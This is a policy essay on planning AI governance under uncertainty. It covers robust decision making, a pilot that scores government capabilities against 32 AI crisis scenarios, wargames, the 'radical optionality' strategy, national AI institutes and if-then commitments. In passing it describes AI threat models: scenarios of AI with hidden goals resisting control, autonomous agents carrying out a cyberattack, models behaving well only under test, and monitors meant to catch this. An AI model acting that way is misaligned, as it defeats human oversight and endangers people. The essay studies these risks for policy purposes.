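Three or six futures are too few to test a real policy. Robust decision making, the method Lempert applies to climate policy, uses a very large number of them. Popper defines a robust plan as one that performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide variety of plausible futures. To find one, officials and analysts go through a cycle:

1. They agree on goals and list measures that might achieve them.
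2. They generate many futures by varying the assumptions they are unsure of, such as the speed of progress or the risk of repeal, and use computer models to estimate how each measure does in each future.
3. They look for the conditions under which each measure fails.
4. They revise the measures to remove those weaknesses, or invent new ones, and run the test again.

This method only requires people to agree on the decision, whereas predict-then-act planning requires them to agree on what the future will be like. For example, someone who expects AI to stall could accept a testing agency because it is cheap, and someone who expects a catastrophe could accept it because it is better than nothing.

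Lempert demonstrates the method on greenhouse gas emissions, looking for a robust mix of carbon taxes and subsidies for new technology. AI planners have less evidence to work with. Nobody has measured how much a licensing law reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so anyone modeling the law would have to guess. Simulating ten thousand futures would show how much the results depend on that guess, but would not make the guess more accurate.

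Popper warns that elaborate predictive models can give planners an illusion of control, and that users gradually forget the assumptions behind them. The same could easily happen with a model of many futures. A chart based on ten thousand simulations looks more authoritative than a table with three invented columns, even if both rest on the same guess about licensing.

### Adaptive pathways and signposts

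In the example, licensing fails if progress is slow, and evaluation capacity is not enough if progress is fast and the systems are dangerous. One revision is to build the evaluation agency now and switch to licensing if the agency finds that models are becoming dangerous and safety methods are not keeping up. Planners call a set of such routes *adaptive pathways*, and officials use signposts to judge when to consider switching.

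Popper means something more formal than the rough idea of a Plan B that officials always have. Officials agree on the signposts, decide in advance what they would do at each one, and compare that course with the alternatives. They can then act more quickly and are less able to explain away a warning.

Suppose the adaptive plan scores −1, 3 and 5 in the three futures. It does slightly worse than immediate licensing in the dangerous future because the licences arrive later. Its largest regret is only 1, compared with 3 for evaluation capacity alone. If the signpost appears too late to help, the plan does no better than evaluation capacity alone and its largest regret rises to 3. A false alarm would also do harm, because the government would needlessly impose strict licences on companies whose safety methods worked.

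A signpost therefore has to come at least one lead time before the government needs the new measure. Suppose a licensing office takes 18 months to set up, and officials want it running before AI systems reach some dangerous time horizon. If horizons double every 131 days, they will grow about 18-fold in that time, so the signpost has to be set at about one-eighteenth of the dangerous horizon. At METR's slowest rate it could be set at one-seventh, and at the fastest it would have to be set at about one-seventieth. An early signpost is much more likely to give a false alarm, and officials need a forecast of the pace of AI progress to decide how early to set it.

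Someone also has to keep the plan up to date. Mengesha and colleagues note that the scenarios that American homeland-security planners wrote in the mid-2000s still shaped the list of required capabilities long after the threats had changed. Popper describes a similar problem at the Pentagon, where agreeing on a set of planning scenarios took so much negotiation that nobody wanted to reopen the agreement.

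### A pilot with 32 AI crises

An August 2026 pilot by Mengesha and colleagues is the most direct attempt to apply these ideas to AI. The five researchers worked through an AI governance training programme and had no direct funding. They collected scenarios from published work and judged by hand which government capabilities would help in each, without building a computer model.

They chose three yes-or-no questions for each of four classes of threat and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers, to avoid using only the scenarios that came to mind.

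| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has recursive self-improvement happened? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? |
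| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, so applying them to each of four classes gives 32 scenarios. The team wanted varied scenarios and did not try to pick the most likely crises.

The researchers described each capability as an action on a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. They then rated it against each scenario with three yes-or-no gates and two three-point scales:

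| Criterion | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Applicable (gate) | Does the crisis create a need for this capability? |
| Deployable (gate) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? |
| Necessary (gate) | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? |
| Effectiveness (1–3) | From no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis |
| Externalities (1–3) | From costing only money and effort to severe or lasting harm to others |

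Raters had to write down their reasons before giving a score. They also assumed that any earlier step the capability relied on was missing, and that every later step was in place. This makes the ratings easier to compare but of little use for judging how well several capabilities would work together.

The team then applied five decision rules, each a possible government strategy, and calculated the share of scenarios in which a capability passed.

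| Decision rule | When a capability passes in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It applies, is at least partly effective and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's survival |

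These are all forms of satisficing, because they count the scenarios in which a capability is good enough. The name "no-regret" is a little misleading, because it means only that the capability helps without causing severe harm. Another capability might still have done much better.

### What the pilot found

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this result holds up, a government could start on both before settling how much risk it will accept. For example, it could decide in advance, at very little cost, which institution would lead in each kind of crisis.

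The results were very different under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions passed in just 4% of scenarios, even though good coordination helps in most crises. Cutting off deployed models passed in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

The agreement among the other four rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because a capability can count under all four even if it is only partly effective. A capability that is moderately useful in many scenarios will therefore tend to do well under all of them. The one rule with a higher threshold produced a different ranking. A government would still have to decide whether it prefers a capability that helps in many crises or one that is decisive in a few.

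Loss of control was the most demanding class of scenario. In some of these scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated were indispensable, so a government that had built 11 of them might still fail. If this is right, gradual preparation may bring little benefit until it is nearly complete. Far fewer capabilities were indispensable in the biological scenarios. The gap between what governments would need and what they could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks.

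The researchers also looked for capabilities that were needed when human survival was at stake but not in global catastrophes. The few they found all involved containment, by cutting off computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. A government that wanted to prepare for the very worst cases could start with these, although only seven scenarios put human survival at stake.

In one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the listed capabilities was indispensable. Either the list lacked something important, or an emergency response is the wrong answer to that kind of danger, because a government probably cannot fix a permanent shift in power with the tools it uses for a cyberattack.

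The team had time to rate only 13 of its 65 capabilities, so these results rest on very few judgements. Rating the full list against 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments per rater. The team tried using language models as raters, but says that someone would have to check them against experts first. It also reports inconsistent numbers of scenarios, with 32 in the design, 28 in the discussion of limitations and 29 in one chart.

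The pilot also leaves out costs, and it assumes a generally competent government rather than examining what any particular country can do. It ranks capabilities without showing how to divide a budget among them or when to start building the ones a government might need later. The exact percentages deserve little weight. The method is more valuable, because another team can change an axis or a rating and see how the ranking changes.

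### Scenario sets and crisis exercises

Governments more often use a handful of detailed scenarios than a large matrix. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by Britain's Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five possible worlds. Officials began with six major uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how well countries cooperate. They gave no probabilities and assumed no new British policy, so that a department could test its own policy in each world.

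Choosing a few scenarios means discarding many others. For the first version, in 2023, officials combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties to get 32 combinations. They eliminated the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new version still has five scenarios, although the extremes of its six uncertainties would give 64 combinations.

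One missing combination that matters for the licensing example is the fastest AI progress with safety methods that work. "Take-Off" is the only British scenario with the fastest progress, and its AI systems have hidden goals and resist human control. In "Augmented Growth", systems are mostly safe, but progress is slower. A department that used only these five scenarios would never test its policy against that combination.

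The scenarios also went out of date quickly. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) included scenarios called "AI Disappoints" and "AI 'Wild West'". Officials completely rewrote the set for 2026. In the mildest new scenario, "Slow Burn", AI systems write nearly all code by 2030. Progress now described as slow is much faster than what most planners would have called slow in 2023.

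The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote ten scenarios and looked for conclusions that held across them. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* recommends more technical expertise inside government, faster ways to revise policy, and better foresight. These seem sensible but are too general to help a minister choose between licensing and testing. CFG seems aware of the problem, since it wants governments to pair scenarios with specific, quantified projections, whereas the British office deliberately left likelihoods out.

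RAND's exercises produce much more specific information about decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior American national security officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out and are spreading around the world.

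Before participants knew who the attacker was, they could not find one response that suited every possibility. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise forces to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its cooperation. The best preparation may therefore be a better way to identify the attacker, because the right response depends on who it is.

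Participants considered some measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They called these "no-regret", which seems right for stronger defences but doubtful for isolating data centres. Isolating a data centre that turns out not to be compromised could harm hospitals and businesses, and participants said they did not know how much damage their emergency measures would do.

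In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a different scenario ten times with 119 participants. In this scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Participants in the cyberattack exercise wanted better analysis of AI systems and tougher infrastructure instead, which shows how strongly the scenario affects the needs people identify.

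Exercises are good at exposing missing legal powers or plans, but they are weak evidence about what would really happen. In the four cyberattack runs, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts, and the designers had decided in advance that the AI would escape. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on 43 games played over four years and found that AI races were destabilising and international cooperation was crucial. This record is much longer, but the observations come from the games' own facilitators, and the players were responding to rules someone had written.

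### Whoever chooses the futures influences the result

Planners can get the answer they want from any of these methods by choosing which futures to include, and they can easily skew the result by accident. In the licensing example, if officials drop the slow-progress column from the original table, the largest regret is 1 for licensing and 3 for evaluation capacity. Licensing then becomes the better choice, even though neither measure has changed.

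Real planners may be doing something close to this. CFG considers scenarios without major disruption unlikely. When Mengesha and colleagues compared their scenarios with the five British worlds, each scenario fitted at least two worlds, but overall the scenarios fitted "Take-Off" much better than "Slow Burn". The pilot's rankings therefore show which preparations hold up across many kinds of fast and dangerous progress, but are less informative about whether the same preparations would be worthwhile if AI progress slowed.

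The choice of measures to compare can affect the result as much as the choice of futures. Suppose an official adds a complete pause on AI development to the original example, with scores of −8, 0 and 8. Its largest regret is 8, so nobody using minimax regret would choose it. But adding it raises the best available score in the dangerous future from 6 to 8, which increases evaluation capacity's largest regret from 3 to 5. Licensing's largest regret stays at 4, so licensing replaces evaluation capacity as the preferred measure. An advocate could therefore help one proposal by adding another that would not itself be chosen.

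Declaring the axes in advance, as Mengesha and colleagues did, makes this kind of manipulation easier to spot but does not prevent it. Someone still chose the axes, and the team says that different researchers would have chosen different ones. A more demanding test would be to have sceptics of AI risk and people who fear catastrophe each write half the scenarios. The case for calling a measure robust would be much stronger if both groups' scenarios supported it.

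### Does robustness favour bland measures?

Measures that help a little in many futures, such as better coordination, more expertise and more testing, tend to be uncontroversial. The pilot's most popular capabilities and CFG's recommendations fit this description, but a government could adopt them all and still be unable to stop a dangerous model.

This objection is partly right. A rule that counts the futures in which a measure is good enough gives no extra weight to preventing a catastrophe. Minimax regret is less vulnerable to the objection, because a large enough loss in a single future determines the result. If strict licensing scored 12 in the dangerous future instead of 6, the largest regret would be 9 for evaluation capacity and 4 for licensing, so minimax regret would favor licensing.

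A government can also combine measures. It could fund both the coordination that the pilot favours under most rules and the power to cut off deployed models, which was the most decisive capability. The pilot's short list for the worst cases includes strong containment measures. Shutting down large amounts of computing power would be expensive, and companies and voters might strongly resist giving a government the authority to do this in advance. A lack of political will may therefore push plans towards mild measures more than the decision rule does.

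### Probabilities return unannounced

Planners who decline to state probabilities still rely on implicit ones. Mengesha and colleagues counted the share of scenarios in which a capability helped, which gave every scenario the same weight, as if all were equally likely. Their set had eight scenarios in each of four classes, so a capability that helps only in loss-of-control crises could score at most 25%. Without the biological class, it could have scored up to 33%. The researchers acknowledge that their mix of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting.

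Minimax regret does not involve counting futures, but someone still has to decide which ones are plausible enough to include. That choice is also a judgement about probability, with an unwritten cut-off. Britain's official risk assessment, by contrast, states its cut-offs: it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. Stating the cut-offs lets critics challenge them more precisely. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, object that these limits exclude many of the AI risks a government most needs to consider.

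It would be more honest to reintroduce the probabilities openly and calculate how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. In the original example, licensing never has the highest expected value if the dangerous future is less than 25% likely, and always does if it is more than 50% likely. Two ministers who put the probability at 5% and 20% differ by a factor of four, but both should reject licensing. If they put it at 20% and 60%, their disagreement about the future of AI changes the decision, and no decision rule can resolve it.

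## Building the capacity to act later

Two ministers who disagree about whether to license AI models may still agree to fund an agency that tests them, because both would want to know the results. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock built a strategy they call *radical optionality* around such spending. Governments following it avoid overregulating in the short term while they quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal authority to regulate well later.

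### The argument for radical optionality

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that developers will build *transformative AI* within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will create or how best to manage them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
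4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so a government that waits until transformative AI exists will be too late.

They favor postponing detailed rules because of uncertainty about the AI systems, but they would start building the institution now because that takes years.

The strategy is "radical" because they think governments should spend almost any amount of money, effort and political capital on it, as long as the measures do not hold back innovation. They write that even if the money for a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, the other 5% would justify it a thousand times over. For that to be true, the benefit of a measure that worked would have to be 20,000 times its cost. A $50 million agency would have to produce $1 trillion in benefits, which is possible if it helps to avert a catastrophe but is a lot to assume of every measure on their list.

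The conclusion depends most on the assumption about lead times. Someone who expects several years of clear warning could accept the other three assumptions and still prefer to wait.

### What each measure makes possible

| Measure | Later decision it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Companies publish safety policies and report test results to the government | Whether to impose binding rules, and against which risks |
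| The law protects employees who report dangers | Whether to investigate a company whose official reports look fine |
| Agencies and allied governments share information securely | How to respond together in an emergency |
| Governments and independent groups test models | Whether a particular model is safe enough to release |
| Companies protect their models and research secrets from theft | Whether to delay or restrict a dangerous model |
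| Governments hire more experts than their current work requires | Whether to begin strict regulation at short notice |
| Congress leaves state AI laws alone until it has a federal policy | Which state rules to keep, copy or override |

Winter and Bullock distinguish *transparency* duties, which require a company to publish information, from *reporting* duties, which require it to send information to a government office. Anyone can examine a published safety policy, so outside researchers can do some of the regulator's work. But publishing the details of how a company guards its models would help thieves, so those details have to go to an office that can keep them secret. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require publication. This suits states, which generally lack the means to handle confidential reports securely, and Winter and Bullock would leave reporting duties to the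 federal government. They estimate that the abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

Whistleblower protection is meant to help employees reveal what companies leave out of their reports. California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a developer can create a dangerous model without breaking the law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks.

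A bipartisan US Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close this gap by protecting people who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if it breaks no law. American railway workers already have similar protection. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it generally does not cover reports of dangers that break no EU law. Such laws have some drawbacks, since a disgruntled employee could bring a weak lawsuit or leave with trade secrets. They also depend on the other measures in the list, because an agency can make little use of a warning that nobody there understands.

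Security against theft also has to be in place before it is needed. A company can withhold a new model after finding that it can break into hospital networks, but this achieves little if a foreign intelligence service already has a copy. Winter and Bullock want the government to write detailed security standards and make them a condition of federal contracts, as the Pentagon already does for cybersecurity.

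They consider hiring the most important measure and also the hardest, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. One of their ideas is a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call up in an emergency. They would have the EU resist pressure to balance the nationalities of its recruits.

They oppose early preemption because Congress rarely acts. It passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a broad ban on state AI laws would probably last for years with no federal rules in their place. They do want national rules eventually, but they want Congress to settle those rules before it overrides the state laws that conflict with them.

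### When preparation pays for itself

In finance, an option is the right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed today. Its holder pays a little for the right and may never use it. A government that funds a testing agency is in a similar position, and preparing early pays if:

p(need) × p(warning time is shorter than lead time) × loss avoided > cost

The middle term is there because building early gains nothing when there is enough warning to build later. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the country will need the agency and, if so, a 60% chance that the need will arrive faster than the government could build one. Building the agency early would cost 1 unit, and having it ready would avoid a loss of 20 units. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.6 × 20 = 3.6 units, well above the cost. With the other numbers unchanged, building early would be worthwhile as long as the chance of needing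 the agency was above about 8%.

But this assumes that the agency will still be competent when it is needed, and that somebody with authority will act on its findings. If each condition has an independent 50% chance of being met, the expected benefit falls to 0.9 units and the agency is no longer worth its cost. The recent history of the American testing centre shows that neither condition is guaranteed.

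The option to act later also has little value if its holder learns nothing before having to decide. If models can recognise tests and behave well during them, an agency might run every test correctly and still not know when to recommend restrictions. Funding therefore has to cover better tests as well as testers.

Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that preparing too little for transformative AI would be far worse than preparing too much. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have hired experts and built test facilities earlier than necessary, but both would have been useful anyway.

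They also present the case against acting early. Premature rules can favour large companies over startups, restrict open-source developers and hinder AI systems that defend against attacks. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The argument that acting too late is worse than acting too early can also justify almost any amount of precaution, since its supporters can always point to a possible catastrophe.

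People who say overpreparation imposes little burden seem to be thinking of evaluators and monitoring, while people who say it imposes a heavy burden seem to be thinking of regulation. The argument therefore supports most of Winter and Bullock's list much better than it supports a licensing law. Advocates of licensing need to argue separately that its burdens are justified now.

Sarma and colleagues recommend spending on things that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate models. They concede that many of these preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, so they argue for starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly.

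Some preparation is useful even without transformative AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging but survivable AI accidents to become a normal part of life. He argues that countries which withstand them well could overtake countries that developed advanced AI first. For such accidents, the formula's chance of need is much higher and the loss from each one is much smaller. If the chance of need is 90%, a measure that costs 1 unit is worthwhile even if it avoids a loss of only 2 units (0.9 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.08). In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its long-term options open, whatever course AI takes.

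### The British and American institutes

Britain has gone furthest in building this kind of capacity. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is a research directorate inside a government department. It tests the most powerful models, often before release, but it is not a regulator. In October 2026, after a series of AI security incidents, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also announces £165 million for a programme on AI and biological threats.

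The American counterpart is much weaker, although most leading AI companies are American. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

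The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the centre's parent institute took over temporarily. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

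The centre may also be losing its independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked its officials to report informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

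Congress could make the centre harder to abolish by establishing it in law. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would do this and authorise the centre's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would not by itself persuade good staff to stay, however.

### What the institutes contributed in 2026

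The summer's incidents do not reflect well on public institutions. Hugging Face itself disclosed the July break-in, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. News of Fall's resignation came the next day, so the American centre lost its director just when the government needed its advice. The detailed reports published in August came from OpenAI and two private research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

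Britain's institute has been more useful, mainly for its measurements. It found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister can infer that restricting a dangerous hacking capability might gain only a few months before anyone can download a model with a similar one.

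The institute's hardest hacking test showed that even a well-funded institute can struggle to build tests as fast as models improve. Staff spent five months building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through it in just over five hours, the first time the institute used it. The network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the model could do the same to a well-guarded company.

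Because Britain started its institute in 2023, it already had a team that knew how to test models and could put new money to use. A country that founds an institute after an attack has to recruit such a team first. The British institute's work did not prevent an incident, and it had no legal power to do so.

### The case for leaving innovators alone

Supporters of *permissionless innovation*, such as the writer Adam Thierer, think governments should enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise let companies experiment. They argue that regulators are more likely to notice accidents they fail to prevent than benefits they delay. Their best example is nuclear energy. Strict regulation made nuclear plants too expensive to build, and Winter and Bullock accept that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear power would have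 prevented. The American government's relaxed approach to the early internet looks much better in hindsight.

Winter and Bullock reply that almost nobody would apply this approach to nuclear weapons. They argue that if AI becomes comparably important to national security, governments will regulate it, and an unprepared, panicked government will probably do it badly. In a shorter essay, Bullock (2026) adds that companies might themselves prefer competent, targeted rules if public demand for regulation suddenly surged. This is a good reply to someone who expects AI to become that powerful, but a much weaker one to someone who expects an ordinary technology. Winter and Bullock explicitly decline to argue about which expectation is right.

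### The case for precaution now

Advocates of precaution want strict rules now, such as a licensing system like the one for new medicines, which would require a company to show that its model is safe before releasing it. Their best argument against Winter and Bullock also appeals to optionality. A government can keep its options open by avoiding irreversible steps, but companies take such steps too, for instance when they release a dangerous open-weight model. A government that declines to regulate development for five years may therefore lose the options it most wanted to keep.

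Winter and Bullock answer that authoritarian countries would probably carry on with AI research while democracies restricted themselves. They add that the benefits of AI could be as vast as the risks, because it might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that new technologies have usually done more good than harm, which they admit is a rough rule of thumb. That rule seems weak here, since it comes from technologies that people survived. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) make the more practical objection that a government that regulates early may lack the expertise to enforce its own rules. But this is a reason to hire experts first and start licensing soon afterwards, rather than to delay licensing until transformative AI arrives.

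They also argue that their own measures are politically realistic and stricter ones are not. In April 2026 they wrote that a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. The backlash against data centres in the November midterms made that judgement look much less certain, although a national moratorium still seems unlikely.

### The case for private governance

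The policy writer Dean Ball thinks AI governance should depend on private bodies at least as much as on governments. Hadfield and Clark hoped that private bodies would bring speed and expertise, and such bodies can also adopt AI tools more easily than a ministry can. Events in 2026 gave Ball's view some support. METR investigated both the Hugging Face break-in and the pace of research at Anthropic, while the American centre published nothing. The White House now relies on private checks as well. It gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

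Yet METR could investigate Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed, and the company decided what to redact. Winter and Bullock point out that private bodies cannot force a company to cooperate, and that private regulators would still need a capable public office to supervise them. With private governance, a government would need fewer experts, but they would have to be able to tell a careful auditor from a lenient one.

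### Whether new powers invite misuse

Regulators with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this risk, but they think that reporting duties, testing and better hiring are hard to abuse. In his newsletter, Import AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic supports all their recommendations but warns that a determined government can stretch a power well beyond what its drafters imagined. In the earlier example, where preparation had a net benefit of 2.6 units, a 13% chance of misuse causing 20 units of harm would cancel the whole benefit.

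The developments at the American centre suggest another kind of misuse. Critics there worry less about overregulation than about officials keeping quiet to please the president or the industry. A testing agency can do harm by giving people false reassurance, and Winter and Bullock say little about this. A legal duty to publish test results, with exceptions for dangerous details, would make them harder to hide.

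Emergency powers are a more serious problem. Winter and Bullock deliberately left them off their list, although a government facing an escaped AI system might need to act within hours. In their example, the US defence department punished Anthropic over its position in a contract negotiation, using or threatening measures such as shutting the company out of military supply chains and forcing it to modify a model. Winter and Bullock think this was probably an abuse, but they note that people might want the government to take the same measures in a real emergency. One safeguard they suggest is a law that allows officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

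Leaving out emergency powers makes the strategy safer but less complete. When Mengesha and colleagues rated responses to AI crises, cutting off deployed models was decisive more often than any other capability. Nothing on Winter and Bullock's list would give a government the authority to do this. A narrow power might be a reasonable compromise, such as one that covers a single model and expires within weeks unless a court extends it.

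### Whether preparation replaces action

The strategy is convenient for AI companies because taxpayers bear most of its costs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a larger role for the American centre. *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Bullock, discusses this convenience. Because the measures cost companies little, their support is weak evidence that the measures are sufficient. It doesn't make the measures bad, though, and a law that companies don't fight is easier to pass. Their response to measures that do cost them something is more informative, and it has been mixed. Some leading developers have asked for mandatory audits, but opponents of SB 53 persuaded California's legislators to drop them from the bill.

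A government can also prepare indefinitely. Founding an institute lets ministers show concern without confronting a powerful industry, and there is always another test to develop. Britain still had no general law on frontier models three years after founding its institute. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. But they do not say how to recognise that moment, and people who disagreed about whether to regulate in April could disagree just as much about whether it had come.

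By December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stricter state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a model is released. The bipartisan SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast the companies' models improve.

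Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, the Secretary might have to rely on advice from a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director when deciding whether to stop a model.

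## Commitments that take effect when a trigger is met

An official deciding whether to halt a dangerous model will face pressure from its developer and perhaps from the president. Governments and companies can make part of that decision beforehand through an *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a stated measure once a stated *trigger* occurs.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this kind of commitment in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only in a form that reliably kept even determined users from getting that help, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do both should neither release nor keep the model, and would probably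 have to pause development when it saw that it was nearing the trigger.

### The five parts of a commitment

A complete commitment states the trigger, the test that detects it, the promised measure, who checks, and the deadline. OpenAI described a much narrower commitment of this kind in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It applies while the company trains and tests its most capable models.

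| Part | Karnofsky's example | OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model gives a novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon | A model has probably crossed a critical security boundary |
| Test | Trials with novices, or simpler substitutes | Automated monitors that inspect the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions |
| Measure | Strong protection against misuse and theft | Pause the activity |
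| Who checks | The company at first, and later outside auditors and regulators | OpenAI's own safety, security and research teams |
| Deadline | Before the company releases or even stores the model | 30 minutes, unless the teams can show that the alarm is false |

OpenAI's rule is stricter about doubt, because teams that are still unsure after half an hour are supposed to pause. A company can easily accept this default when the pause only stops one activity for a while, but it would find the same default much harder to accept for a model it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training.

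Karnofsky's trigger looks vague, so he suggests some figures. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, and a "substantial" chance of success might mean above 10%. But nobody can measure that chance directly. A direct test would require giving one group of novices a laboratory and the model, giving another only the laboratory, and seeing who produced and released a working weapon. Researchers can instead have people attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive.

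In 2024, most developers used tests, such as questions about biology, that were deliberately easier than helping someone build a weapon. A model that does badly on these tests probably cannot replace an expert adviser, but one that does well might not be able to either. As models improve, they pass more of the tests, and developers can no longer rule out the danger with them. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests show that the capability is near.

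### Why it needs no date, and what it still assumes

People can agree to a commitment triggered by a dangerous capability even if they disagree about when, or whether, that capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year expects the commitment to bring safeguards soon, while someone who expects it never to arrive expects to pay for little more than regular testing. A law with a fixed start date, by contrast, can easily come into force too early or too late.

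Developers still need forecasts to prepare, because safeguards take time to build. A developer that starts too late will have to stop and wait when a model reaches the trigger. Anthropic has said that several of its teams had to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. A commitment is therefore a fairly small burden for a well-prepared company, but an unprepared one may lose its place among the leaders.

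The measure also has to be possible. When Karnofsky wrote, nobody knew how to make a model refuse dangerous requests reliably without making it refuse nearly everything. If researchers never solve that problem, a promise to release a model only with reliable safeguards amounts to a promise never to release it, and the people who sign it may not realise this.

These commitments also require choosing the right danger in advance. Karnofsky thinks they suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and he expects some of today's triggers to look irrelevant later. Choosing the wrong danger matters less for measures that help against several dangers, such as protecting models from theft. In a December follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) discussed which other capabilities should serve as triggers.

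### The first company frameworks

Companies first published policies of this kind in late 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. More capable models had to meet stricter requirements, and Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development if it could not comply. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

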